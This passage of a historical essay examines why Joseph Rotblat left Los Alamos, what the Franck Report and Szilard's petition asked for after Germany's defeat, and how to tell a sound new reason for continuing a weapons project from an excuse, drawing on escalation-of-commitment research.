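Agents had been following Rotblat on his trips to Santa Fe, where he spent Saturdays with a friend, Elspeth Bobbs, a young woman from England who was going deaf. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security rule. The agents' reports gave dates and places, so Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless.

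He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The New York Review of Books reports that security officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he told anyone. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had not heard from in years. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he said goodbye to Oppenheimer. A box of his research notes and letters disappeared on the train to New York. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* reports a suspicion that de Silva took it, but nobody has proved it.

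### How far to trust his account

Rotblat wrote the essay somewhat reluctantly, forty years after the events, when he had already spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He told Sherwin that John Holdren, a board member of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had agreed to do something for him only if he wrote it. He also warned readers that he had left out personal matters, and that this did not mean they were unimportant.

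At a public session in 2012, which Wellerstein attended, Brown argued that Rotblat was pushed out rather than simply leaving. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship because he meant to go home after the war, and Groves had let him in as an exception. Groves did not want people taking what they knew about the bomb to other countries. Late in 1944, the Americans and the British fell out over French scientists in the Canadian part of the project who wanted to go back to newly liberated Paris and see their former chief, Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. On Brown's account, Chadwick found it convenient to simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British from his team, including Rotblat.

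Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" to British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where he would revive the department, according to *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025). Brown now calls the departure far more complicated than the "moralistic account" of 1985, "but no less noble". The cover story was partly true, as Rotblat told Sherwin, because he was desperate for news of Tola. In 1945 he learned that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

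How much Brown's argument weakens Rotblat's again depends largely on when Rotblat asked to leave. The French row surfaced in December. If he had already asked in October, the row may explain why Chadwick and the Americans let him go, but not why he asked. If he asked in December, it is harder to separate what he wanted from what suited Chadwick. Rotblat's memory that Chadwick at first opposed the idea is also evidence that he wasn't pushed out, but only Rotblat reports it.

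Little independent testimony exists on why Rotblat left. Martin Underwood's biography, *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), follows Rotblat's own explanation and relies on the essay and the 1998 interview, so it can't confirm them. In *Elspeth Bobbs's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017), Bobbs was sure that Rotblat had been unhappy at Los Alamos, and thought he had found out that Germany and Japan had no bomb and were unlikely to get one. But she also said that he never talked to her about his work, and by 2017 his version had been public for decades, so her interview is better evidence that he was unhappy than of the reason.

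Even so, Rotblat probably did leave because of the news about Germany. He told the story consistently for twenty years, apart from details, and it fits the reason he had given for joining, which was deterrence. Nobody can tell whether the news would have been enough to make him leave if he had been an American with a wife in Santa Fe and no job waiting in Liverpool.

Rotblat continued in nuclear physics after he left. Brown points out that for several years after the war, Rotblat taught it to people he knew would work on the British atomic program. When he left in 1944, the project had lost its purpose for him, and his wider campaign against nuclear weapons came after Hiroshima.

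### The people who stayed

Rotblat did not expect Groves to close the project when Germany was beaten, but he was puzzled that many scientists who had also joined mainly because of Germany stayed. He could not ask them why once he had announced his decision to leave, so the explanations in his essay come from earlier conversations and from much later ones.

The reason Rotblat heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and felt they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. That left them little time, because the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. Others thought the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and put off any effort to control it until there was peace. In 1998 Rotblat added that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners had changed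 many people's minds about using it. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared speaking up would damage their careers.

Rotblat regarded all of these people as a minority with a social conscience. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide what to do with it. He gave no names or numbers, and he was describing people who had stayed when he left, so his judgment is best read as one participant's impression.

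Richard Feynman, a young theorist who stayed, later said that it had never occurred to him to reconsider. Byers describes a BBC interview shortly before Feynman's death in which he said, rather ruefully, that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Robert Wilson, who led the cyclotron group in which Rotblat worked, had more doubts at the time. Oppenheimer was unwilling to discuss the morality of the bomb with him, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*. Yet according to *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle*, Wilson too stayed until the end. He later said he should have considered stopping when Germany was defeated.

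Both men were admitting that they had not stopped to ask whether the German surrender was a reason to leave. Secrecy can't fully explain this, because the surrender was public news, whatever people at Los Alamos had heard about German physicists. The pace of the work probably explains more. Byers contrasts the rush to assemble the bombs at Los Alamos with the project's Chicago laboratory, where the main technical problems had been solved and people had time to talk about what came next.

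The order to keep quiet may also help explain why others stayed. Rotblat left Wilson's own group over the German question, but if he kept his promise, Wilson heard only that he was worried about his wife.

Rotblat did not claim to be a better person than those who stayed. He told Sherwin that in any large group somebody is bound to be at one end of the spectrum, and he attributed his choice partly to his sense of responsibility for the British work. At the end of the essay he asked whether scientists had learned enough not to repeat their mistakes. He was not sure even about himself, because he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

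This surprises people who know him as a campaigner for disarmament. Rotblat helped to found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists meet to discuss nuclear weapons, and Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), a blog post, suggests that he was mostly being precise, as a scientist would be. But his more worrying reason was that he no longer believed his own argument for deterrence and still did not trust himself to resist it in another war. He wrote that moral ideas seem to be "thrown overboard once military action starts", so he thought it most important to keep such a situation from arising.

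## What did the Franck Report and Szilard's petition ask for once Germany was beaten?

In the ten weeks after Germany surrendered, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory wrote the Franck Report and Szilard's petition. In both, they explained that they had worked on the atomic bomb out of fear of Germany, and that this fear was over. They asked the government to restrict the bomb's use against Japan, but did not ask anyone to stop building it. Byers notes that Japan was widely known to lack the resources to make an atomic bomb of its own.

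### The Franck Report

The laboratory, whose cover name was the Metallurgical Laboratory or Met Lab, had built the first reactor and worked on producing plutonium. On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Arthur Compton, who directed the Met Lab, reported this conclusion to his staff, and some of them formed a committee to study the question. Byers, however, suspects Compton told them about the Interim Committee but not its advice.

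James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and refugee from Germany, chaired the group. Its other six members included Leo Szilard, the chemist Glenn Seaborg and Eugene Rabinowitch. Rabinowitch drafted the text, and the group finished it on June 11.

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) called the German threat the "main motivation" for the American effort. It said that until the last day of the war in Europe, the committee had lived in constant apprehension of what Germany might achieve. By that day, Goudsmit had known for five months that Germany had achieved very little. Either the news had not reached Chicago, or the committee was making its past fears sound more reasonable than they were by the end.

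The committee also expected readers to find it strange that the scientists who had started work on this weapon were reluctant to use it. They answered that they had made it in a hurry because Germany might build one and would have no scruples about using it. Army censors blotted out the next sentence, which Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, made out on an original copy. In it, the committee feared that early, unannounced use might lead other nations to see the United States as a "nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not completely sure of the word "nascent".

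Most of the Franck Report is about the arms race that Franck and his colleagues expected after the war. The basic physics was no secret, and the Soviet Union probably had uranium. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.) They argued that having more bombs would not keep the United States safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned might strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities. Without an international agreement, the only protection they could think of was to scatter industry and city populations so widely that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

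A surprise attack on Japan would make that agreement much harder to get. Other countries would hardly trust a proposal to abolish the bomb from a nation that had built it in secret and used it without warning. The committee pointed out that the United States had large stocks of poison gas but had not used them, and that polls showed the public would disapprove of gas even if it shortened the war. The committee also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, since ordinary air raids would already have burned its major cities.

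The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It said the United States could then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a certain region.

All this assumed that international control was possible. If it wasn't, Franck and colleagues thought even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the race. Waiting would let the United States increase its lead, and they expected a new stage of production to provide a substantial stockpile in five or six years. They preferred a world without nuclear weapons, but their second choice was a lasting American lead.

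The Franck Report's preliminary suggestions for control began with uranium ore. Inspectors living near the mines could ensure that no country got enough to separate isotopes on a large scale, but this limit would also rule out nuclear power. A looser system would allow unlimited production but track every pound of uranium. Countries might also agree to dilute their fissionable material, so that using it in weapons would first require two or three years of work on a way to purify it. The committee did not want to rely on signatures and thought any attempt to obstruct the inspectors should count as breaking the agreement.

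### Szilard's petition

Szilard wanted to make the moral case directly to President Truman. In the first draft, dated July 3 and published as *Leo Szilard’s Petition to the President* (Szilard, 1945), he called atomic bombs primarily a means for the "ruthless annihilation of cities". He compared the American air raids on Japan with the German raids on England, which Americans had condemned a few years earlier. He asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people at the Met Lab signed this draft.

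Szilard sent copies of the petition to colleagues at two other project sites, Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he admitted that the chance of influencing events might be small, but thought it important for many scientists to go on record. He noted that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though those Germans would have risked their lives and liberty, while the scientists risked only their superiors' displeasure.

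Szilard then rewrote the petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), is dated July 17. Its signers asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, they asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard dropped the passage on ruthlessness and added one on America's lead, which he thought carried an "obligation of restraint".

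Neither draft of Szilard's petition objected absolutely to using the bomb. Even the first allowed that the country might have to reconsider if Japan refused public terms, and Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, therefore argues that the two drafts were nearly the same. But the closing request did change. The first draft simply opposed using the bomb for the present, while the later one included an exception.

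That exception might have applied soon afterward, when the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration on July 26 and Japan did not accept them. The declaration left the emperor's future open, so the signers could have objected that the terms were not detailed enough. It also did not mention the atomic bomb, but the petition had not asked for a warning, so the signers could not have objected to that omission.

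Seventy people, including Szilard, signed the final version of his petition. Their signatures were spread across nine copies, which partly explains why later writers have given totals as high as 155. The signers included Eugene Wigner, a leading physicist, and many junior chemists, biologists and research assistants.

### The use of the bomb and the work on it

Szilard's petition said its signers had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defense might be a counterattack with the same weapon. It continued: "Today, with the defeat of Germany, this danger is averted." Because the petition tied the end of the danger to Germany's defeat, which was public knowledge, scientists could sign it without knowing about the Strasbourg papers.

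A bomb meant for a counterattack has no obvious use once the only enemy that might have had one is beaten. The Franck Report and Szilard's petition both concluded that using it first, against a country without one, needed its own justification. Neither said the same about making it, or asked scientists to resign or slow down, whereas Rotblat thought he had no reason to take part once the German threat was gone. Franck and his colleagues even hoped that further development would get ample support if control proved impossible.

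The scientists had practical reasons to concentrate on the bomb's use. The final petition is dated July 17, the day after the first test, and the Met Lab had largely finished its share of the work, so a strike in Chicago would not have stopped the bombs that summer.

Officials in Washington received accounts of the scientists' views that left out the conditions under which Franck's committee would have accepted using the bomb. Kirstein shows that Compton, in his cover note to the Franck Report, described the report as a proposal to outlaw any use of the bomb in war. George Harrison, who chaired the Interim Committee when Secretary of War Stimson was away, told Stimson that the scientists rejected using the bomb against any enemy at that time.

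### What Oppenheimer and Teller replied

Compton sent the Franck Report to Washington on June 12 and promised that the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel would comment on it within days. The panel consisted of Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and the physicist Ernest Lawrence. The panel replied on June 16, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), that it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

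Their reasons were that the country had an obligation to save American lives and that using the bomb might also improve international relations, since the aim should be to prevent war rather than to get rid of one weapon. But they also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it and inviting suggestions for cooperation, which would have partly addressed the Franck committee's worry about trust.

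The panel had good reason to doubt that a demonstration would end the war. Franck's committee doubted that even destroying a city would make Japan surrender, and an explosion on an empty island was unlikely to do more. But the committee had proposed the demonstration mainly to make a postwar agreement possible, and the panel said little about that. The panel's two-page report recommended military use while disclaiming any special competence in political and military problems.

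Szilard asked the physicist Edward Teller, who was at Los Alamos, for help. Teller (1945) declined in *Edward Teller’s Reply to Szilard’s Request*. He wrote that he had no hope of clearing his conscience and had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him. He saw no chance of outlawing a single weapon, since the more decisive it was, the more surely someone would use it. He thought the only hope was to convince people that the next war would be fatal, and that "actual combat use might even be the best thing" for this purpose. He also argued that the accident of having made the bomb did not entitle scientists to a say in how the country used it.

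Teller refused to sign the petition, but he was the one who raised the question of leaving. He wrote that if Szilard convinced him, he would quit working rather than protest, and he asked whether Szilard and his friends thought it was a crime to continue.

Later in life Teller sometimes claimed that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima, and *Martian Perspectives* (2012) contrasts that claim with this letter. Kirstein writes that Oppenheimer blocked the petition at Los Alamos because he believed scientists should not try to influence such decisions. Gest, in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, thinks Oppenheimer only talked Teller out of circulating it. Either way, the petition did not circulate at Los Alamos, so nobody knows how many people there would have signed.

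The petition also met opposition at Oak Ridge. The chemist George Parker already saw the Soviet Union as a reason to use the bomb. He wrote to Compton on July 16 that the bomb would help American diplomacy to tame the "Russian ego". He and a colleague drew up a counterpetition that accused Szilard of endangering the project's security.

### How the petition missed Truman

Szilard reluctantly agreed to use official channels. On July 19 he gave Compton the signed copy in a sealed envelope, addressed so that only someone authorized to open the president's mail would see the names. Compton passed the papers to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, a deputy of General Groves. Nichols sent them to Groves on July 25 and recommended forwarding them to the president with comments. Groves kept them for about a week, and they reached Stimson's office on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima.

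They went no further. The Interim Committee's secretary gave the reasons in a 1946 memorandum, which Gest found in the National Archives: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the Scientific Panel, and Truman was out of the country.

Groves had also sought evidence against Szilard. On July 4, 1945, he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had once employed Szilard, to ask about a meeting between the two men (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, Groves, 1945). When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified again. The officer who passed on the order guessed that Groves did not want readers to think dissension had slowed the project. The petition stayed secret until 1958.

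Truman might not have changed his mind if he had read Szilard's petition. Knebel and Bailey report in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* that two objections did reach him: one from Ralph Bard, the undersecretary of the Navy, who wanted to warn Japan, and one from a project engineer who wrote that the bomb "must not be permitted to exist on earth". Gest cites Truman's aide Clark Clifford, who recalled Truman telling him that he had considered a demonstration and decided it would not be enough.

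### The Chicago poll

While the petition was on its way, Compton had the Met Lab's scientists polled. Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist there, gave five options to the section chiefs, who showed them to some of their staff. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 votes, all cast in one afternoon.

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to bring a quick surrender at the least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
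| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate the bomb in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then offer a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but withhold it from military use | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

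The dispute concerns the second option. Kirstein explains that a "military demonstration" could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that people also used the term as a euphemism for bombing a range of targets. Nichols added the first two options and concluded that 61% favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third and found that 72% wanted a demonstration first. Gest considers this reading correct.

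Both sums include the same 69 people. Nichols was partly right, because they did agree to some military action in Japan. But they also asked for a pause before "full use", so he had no good reason to treat them as supporters of the existing plan. Someone who pictured a bomb on a naval base might well have regarded Hiroshima as the full use they wanted to delay.

The rest of the result is clearer. Only 19 of the 150 wanted no military use in the war, and 23 wanted the Army to do whatever was most effective. Three chose to keep the bomb secret and not use it, which is roughly what the Franck Report had advised if international control looked hopeless.

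### Why Chicago and not Los Alamos?

The Chicago scientists had more time because their main work was done. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) adds that Chicago's distance from the other sites left them more room for second thoughts.

Scientists in Chicago had also been planning for peacetime since the summer of 1944, when Zay Jeffries, an industrial metallurgist, proposed a study of the future of nuclear research. Eilbert (2025), in *Nucleonics*, describes the report a committee delivered that November, which covered government funding, the danger of private monopolies and the balance between secrecy and openness. Historians have also seen in it early arguments for international arms control. According to Byers, younger scientists organized their own seminars, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. By the time Germany surrendered, many people in Chicago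 had spent months thinking about the bomb as a postwar problem.

Eilbert warns that the archives encourage historians to explain the protest as a matter of individual conscience, because the University of Chicago holds many personal papers of scientists who later campaigned for arms control.

At Oak Ridge, eighteen scientists signed a version of Szilard's petition that asked for a warning to Japan. Gest, who worked there, counted at least 67 signatures, including his own, on another text that called for a demonstration. Together, the two texts drew more signatures than the petition did in Chicago. Some signers, including Gest, had moved from Chicago's Met Lab in 1943 and may have brought its influence with them. But the number of signatures also depended on whether anyone was allowed to hand out a petition, so the lack of signatures from Los Alamos is weak evidence of what people there thought.

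### Would an earlier protest have done more?

Kutchesfahani (2020), in *Prominent nuclear scientists did not recommend the atomic bombings of Japan*, suggests that the bombings might not have happened if the Truman administration had followed the Franck Report. That is probably true, but the administration was little inclined to follow it, and people with far better access had already tried to persuade it.

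In 1944 Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to share the technology openly as a step toward international control. Churchill angrily refused, and in September the two leaders rejected the idea in writing. On September 30 Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, recommended to Stimson that a demonstration come before any direct military use. Bush and Conant later sat on the Interim Committee when it recommended using the bomb without warning.

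Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt in March 1945 on the danger that nuclear weapons would pose to American cities after the war. Roosevelt died in April with Einstein's letter introducing Szilard unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. By Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable.

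Officials had also been thinking about Japan for longer than most of the scientists realized. Byers quotes the minutes of a May 1943 meeting where the project's Military Policy Committee already favored a Japanese fleet as the first target, partly because Japan would learn less than Germany from a bomb that failed to explode. She also cites several historians who found no sign that anyone systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. Germany's defeat therefore did not remove these planners' target. The historian Barton Bernstein, whom Gest quotes with approval, thought that by 1945 the project had too much momentum for a petition to stop it.

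All of these were attempts to persuade, and officials could ignore them without harming the project. Groves would have had to respond if many physicists at Los Alamos had refused to continue in the winter of 1944–45, when the bombs were unfinished and the Army could not have replaced the physicists quickly. They might have won a warning or a demonstration, or at least a delay.

But that winter Germany was still fighting, and few of these physicists knew what Goudsmit had found in Strasbourg. Germany surrendered only ten weeks before the first test. A protest early enough to have that kind of leverage would probably have required someone to tell the scientists in December 1944 that there was no German bomb.

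## When is a new reason for staying a good one, and when is it an excuse?

By the spring of 1945, the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the German threat. Martin Sherwin, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994), wrote that the race against German scientists had become "a race against the war itself" even before Truman took office that April. Many of the people who stayed had found a substitute rationale, a reason for continuing that replaces the original one after it fails.

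### How the project outlived the German threat

A large program continues unless someone decides to stop it, and that decision usually falls to the people who approved the spending. On March 27, 1945, the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. According to Groves's note of the conversation, which Byers quotes, he replied that he had heard no such rumors and that backing out would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized, urged or even permitted the work. That answer explains why officials did not want to stop, but it does not justify dropping an atomic bomb.

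Other people had better reasons, and at least five were in use by July 1945.

| Reason for continuing | Who held it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Using the bomb to end the war with Japan | Roosevelt and Churchill, who agreed that it might "perhaps, after mature consideration" be used on the Japanese; later the Interim Committee | September 1944; June 1945 |
| Saving American soldiers' lives | Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, as the Scientific Panel | June 1945 |
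| Strength against the Soviet Union | Groves, as Rotblat remembered him; James Byrnes, as Szilard remembered him | March 1944; spring 1945 |
| Showing the world the bomb, so that it would choose peace | Oppenheimer; Teller | Late 1944; July 1945 |
| Working on the technical problem | Teller, who told Szilard that the problems interested him | July 1945 |

Not everyone held these reasons firmly. Compton later reported that Lawrence had been reluctant to recommend military use and that others had persuaded him. The evidence on the Soviet Union comes from two men who were appalled by what they heard. Technical interest also kept people working, though it was not much of an argument for staying. Some of Rotblat's colleagues wanted to see whether their calculations were right.

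### Japan was not a second Germany

The war with Japan was the most serious new reason for staying, but it did not rest on fear of a rival's bomb. US intelligence made no major effort to investigate atomic work in Japan because, according to Houghton, officials thought the country lacked the raw materials and industry for a bomb. American scientists respected their Japanese counterparts but said there were too few of them, and Japan had shown no sign of interest. A few Japanese physicists were in fact working on the problem, but according to Byers, separating the uranium would have taken hundreds of tons of ore and a tenth of the country's electrical capacity.

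Nobody could argue that Japan would get the bomb first if the program stopped. A bomb meant to deter Germany could have stayed in storage, but one meant to end the war with Japan had to be dropped, or at least displayed with a believable threat to drop it. Anyone who replaced Germany with Japan as their reason for staying was accepting a much greater harm, and needed a stronger reason than the one they had joined for.

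### Is it wrong to change one's reason?

Changing one's reason for staying isn't suspicious in itself. If people should leave when the facts no longer support their work, they should also be free to stay when other facts support it. After Germany surrendered, the United States was still at war with Japan. American troops were still fighting on Okinawa in June 1945, and planners expected a great many deaths in the invasion of the main Japanese islands, which was due to begin on November 1. A physicist who had always counted the war with Japan as a second sufficient reason for the work still had that reason.

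People who already want to stay may examine a new reason less carefully than they would if they were deciding whether to join. They have colleagues they like, a problem they have nearly solved and years of effort behind them. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, described this in memoirs quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. He and his colleagues had high salaries and were surrounded by a barbed-wire fence, but they were also determined that their country's sacrifices should not be in vain, and they never questioned the importance of the work.

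Edward Teller's campaign for an American hydrogen bomb is a more suspicious case. According to the same publication, which is openly hostile to him, he insisted on the weapon first for personal intellectual reasons and later for geopolitical ones. If that is right, he kept pursuing the same weapon while his argument for it changed, as one would expect if the argument was not what motivated him.

Arthur Compton is harder to judge. In 1942 he wanted the bomb because Germany might have one within a year. In June 1945 he wanted to use it to save American lives. In 1946, with both wars over, he proposed in an essay that an air force equipped with atomic bombs and stationed around the world should act as a world police. Each time his old reason for supporting atomic weapons lapsed, he had a new one. But Byers also writes that Compton thought the United States should do everything it could to keep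 nuclear weapons from totalitarian regimes, which could explain the later two reasons. Someone making excuses could have given the same reasons as someone acting on a steady principle, so the reasons alone don't show which Compton was doing.

### Four tests

Four questions can help tell a sound new reason from an excuse. They apply to anyone whose reasons have shifted, including an AI company. This section applies them to two of the reasons from 1945: ending the war with Japan and showing the world the bomb.

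**Would it have led the person to join at the start?** If the reason is ending the war with Japan, the answer varies from person to person. The United States was already at war with Japan when Los Alamos opened in 1943, and an American physicist might well have gone there to help win that war. But Einstein would not have written his letter to Roosevelt for that reason. He later remarked that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would never have lifted a finger". Showing the world the bomb is a weaker reason by this test, because it would be strange to start building a terrible weapon to warn people about it, unless one was sure that somebody else would build it anyway.

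This test can be too strict, because finishing a half-built project costs less than building it from scratch. Suppose a program costs 10 and will bring a benefit of 4. It isn't worth starting, but once 8 has been spent, paying the last 2 to get 4 is sensible. So a person can have a good reason to finish something they would have been wrong to start. With the atomic bomb, though, the main concern was the harm it would do, and most of that harm still lay ahead in July 1945. If using the bomb does harm of 5, that harm and the remaining spending of 2 add up to 7, which outweighs the benefit of 4 no matter how much has already been spent.

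One test of a new reason is whether the person held it before the first reason failed. The planners' reason for continuing against Japan passes, because they had discussed a Japanese fleet as a target in May 1943, and Roosevelt and Churchill named Japan two months before Alsos reached Strasbourg. Scientists who first thought about Japan after Germany's surrender don't pass. Oppenheimer's view that only use would make the public understand the bomb is a borderline case, because the Federation of American Scientists places it in late 1944, about when the German threat was collapsing. He could have had it earlier from Niels Bohr, who apparently told him in 1943 that the bomb might put an end to war.

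A new reason for staying may be a good one if it rests on new facts. Nobody in 1943 could have cited the casualties on Okinawa, because the battle took place in 1945. A reason should worry people if they could have given it earlier but noticed it only when they needed it.

**Is it clear what evidence would defeat the new reason?** The argument that the bomb was needed against Japan passes this test, because it would fail if Japan surrendered, or was going to surrender soon without the bomb. In early June 1945, some American commanders already believed that blockade and air attack could force a surrender without an invasion. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would certainly have surrendered before the end of 1945, and probably before November 1, even without the bombs, a Soviet declaration of war or a planned invasion. The survey had the benefit of hindsight, and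 historians still dispute its conclusion. But the people who relied on the argument could have checked it, and they made little effort to. The first bomb fell twelve weeks before the planned invasion date, and Byers remarks that people say little about why it could not have waited.

It is much harder to say what evidence would have counted against the hope of showing the world the bomb. Supporters could have said the demonstration worked if nations made peace after Hiroshima, or that things would have been worse without it if nations built more bombs. Martin Deutsch, a physicist at Los Alamos, had a version of this hope that was easier to test. He recalled four decades later that he had feared the United States might keep the bomb secret by not dropping it, then start pushing the Russians around and cause a war. His fear depended on the bomb staying secret, and the Franck Report had given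 good grounds for thinking it would not.

**Does the new reason support the same work at the same speed?** People were dying every week in the Pacific, so anyone who thought the bomb would end the war had reason to build a few bombs quickly. That reason did not extend to producing as much bomb material as possible after Japan surrendered in August, which Stimson had recommended to Truman.

Someone who stayed to show the world the bomb had a reason to hurry if people would understand it only after it had been used in combat, because it then had to be ready before the fighting stopped. Sherwin's phrase about a race against the war fits this reason uncomfortably well, since such a person would have had some cause for disappointment if Japan had surrendered in July 1945. If combat use wasn't necessary, the work could seemingly have gone more slowly, because the lesson would be as true in 1947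 as in 1945.

Ending the war with Japan does fairly well on the tests, at least for people who had cared about that war from the beginning, while showing the world the bomb does badly. But the tests are for detecting excuses, and a sincere reason can still be a bad one. If Rotblat remembered the dinner correctly, Groves wanted the bomb as a weapon against the Soviet Union well before Germany was ruled out as a competitor. In that case he probably didn't invent the aim to keep the project going, but Rotblat was just as entitled to reject it.

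### What the experiments on escalation found

Psychologists have studied a related tendency, escalation of commitment, since Barry Staw published an experiment on it in 1976. It occurs when people put more into a failing course of action because they chose it themselves. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) describe the experiment's design in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*. Participants played a financial executive at a company whose income was falling. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for development. The rest read that someone else had already chosen. All then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and decided how to divide another $20 million between the divisions.

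In Staw's study of roughly 240 participants, people gave a failing division far more money if they had picked it themselves than if someone else had picked it. Who made the first choice should not have affected the second, because the figures were the same either way.

Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, repeated the crucial condition, in which participants had chosen the failing division, and found no escalation. Białek and colleagues used Staw's text in Polish with 365 people. Their participants gave more to whichever division was doing better, and who had chosen it made no detectable difference (p = 0.83 for responsibility, and p = 0.70 for its combination with bad results).

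That study was much larger than the original, but it left out one step. Staw had asked the people who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. The replicators dropped this because it might help people remember the information and so confound the result. But justifying a choice may also be part of what commits people to it, and scientists who have explained to their families and to themselves why they are building a bomb have certainly justified theirs.

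Other results are more favorable to Staw. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) used the standard methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment and it had lost money. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support. FORRT's database entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists one failed replication and one mixed one.

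The wider literature looks more favorable. A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues combined evidence of escalation from business, politics, gambling and private life, though a meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if journals mostly printed the studies that found it. There is also decent evidence for the sunk-cost effect, the broader habit of sticking with something because of what one has already put in. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a plainly better one. Of these people, 23% kept the worse ticket, and ordinary attachment to possessions explained only about a third of this.

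The tendency is probably real, but weaker and more dependent on circumstances than Staw's result suggested. Most people in the lottery experiment took the better ticket.

### From invested money to wartime physics

These findings apply only partly to Los Alamos, because the chosen division in Staw's experiment was failing, while the Manhattan Project was succeeding even though the reason for it had failed. Research on the effect of success is less clear. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) cite studies in which strong earlier performance made managers more confident and more inclined to escalate, and others in which it made them secure enough to let go.

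Most of the scientists had not made the original decision either. Bush and Groves were much closer to Staw's responsible executive than a young physicist who arrived in 1944 was. If responsibility generally makes people escalate, Rotblat, who believed he had started the British work, should have been among the most committed people at Los Alamos. But he left, and he cited that responsibility as part of the reason.

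The participants were also dividing imaginary money, and had no enemy, no comrades at the front and no order to keep quiet. Real pressure could make people more reluctant to give up a project, or make them think about it more carefully, and the experiments don't show which. They give a scientist some reason to distrust a convenient new argument for staying, but they don't show that any particular person at Los Alamos was making excuses. Groves's remark about reputations is better evidence of that than the experiments are.

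Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested advice from Staw and a colleague in a working organization, and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first one. In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, Groves ran both the bomb program and the intelligence effort from 1943, though the intelligence effort was meant to find out whether Germany was still a reason to have a bomb program.

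## How often have rivals' weapons programs been misjudged, and in which direction?

American scientists overestimated Germany during the war, and within four years American intelligence underestimated the Soviet Union. A decade later it overestimated Soviet missiles. Soviet officials believed in an American germ-weapons program that no longer existed. When the United States decided to build the hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union was in fact working on one, as the Americans feared.

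### The Soviet bomb came early

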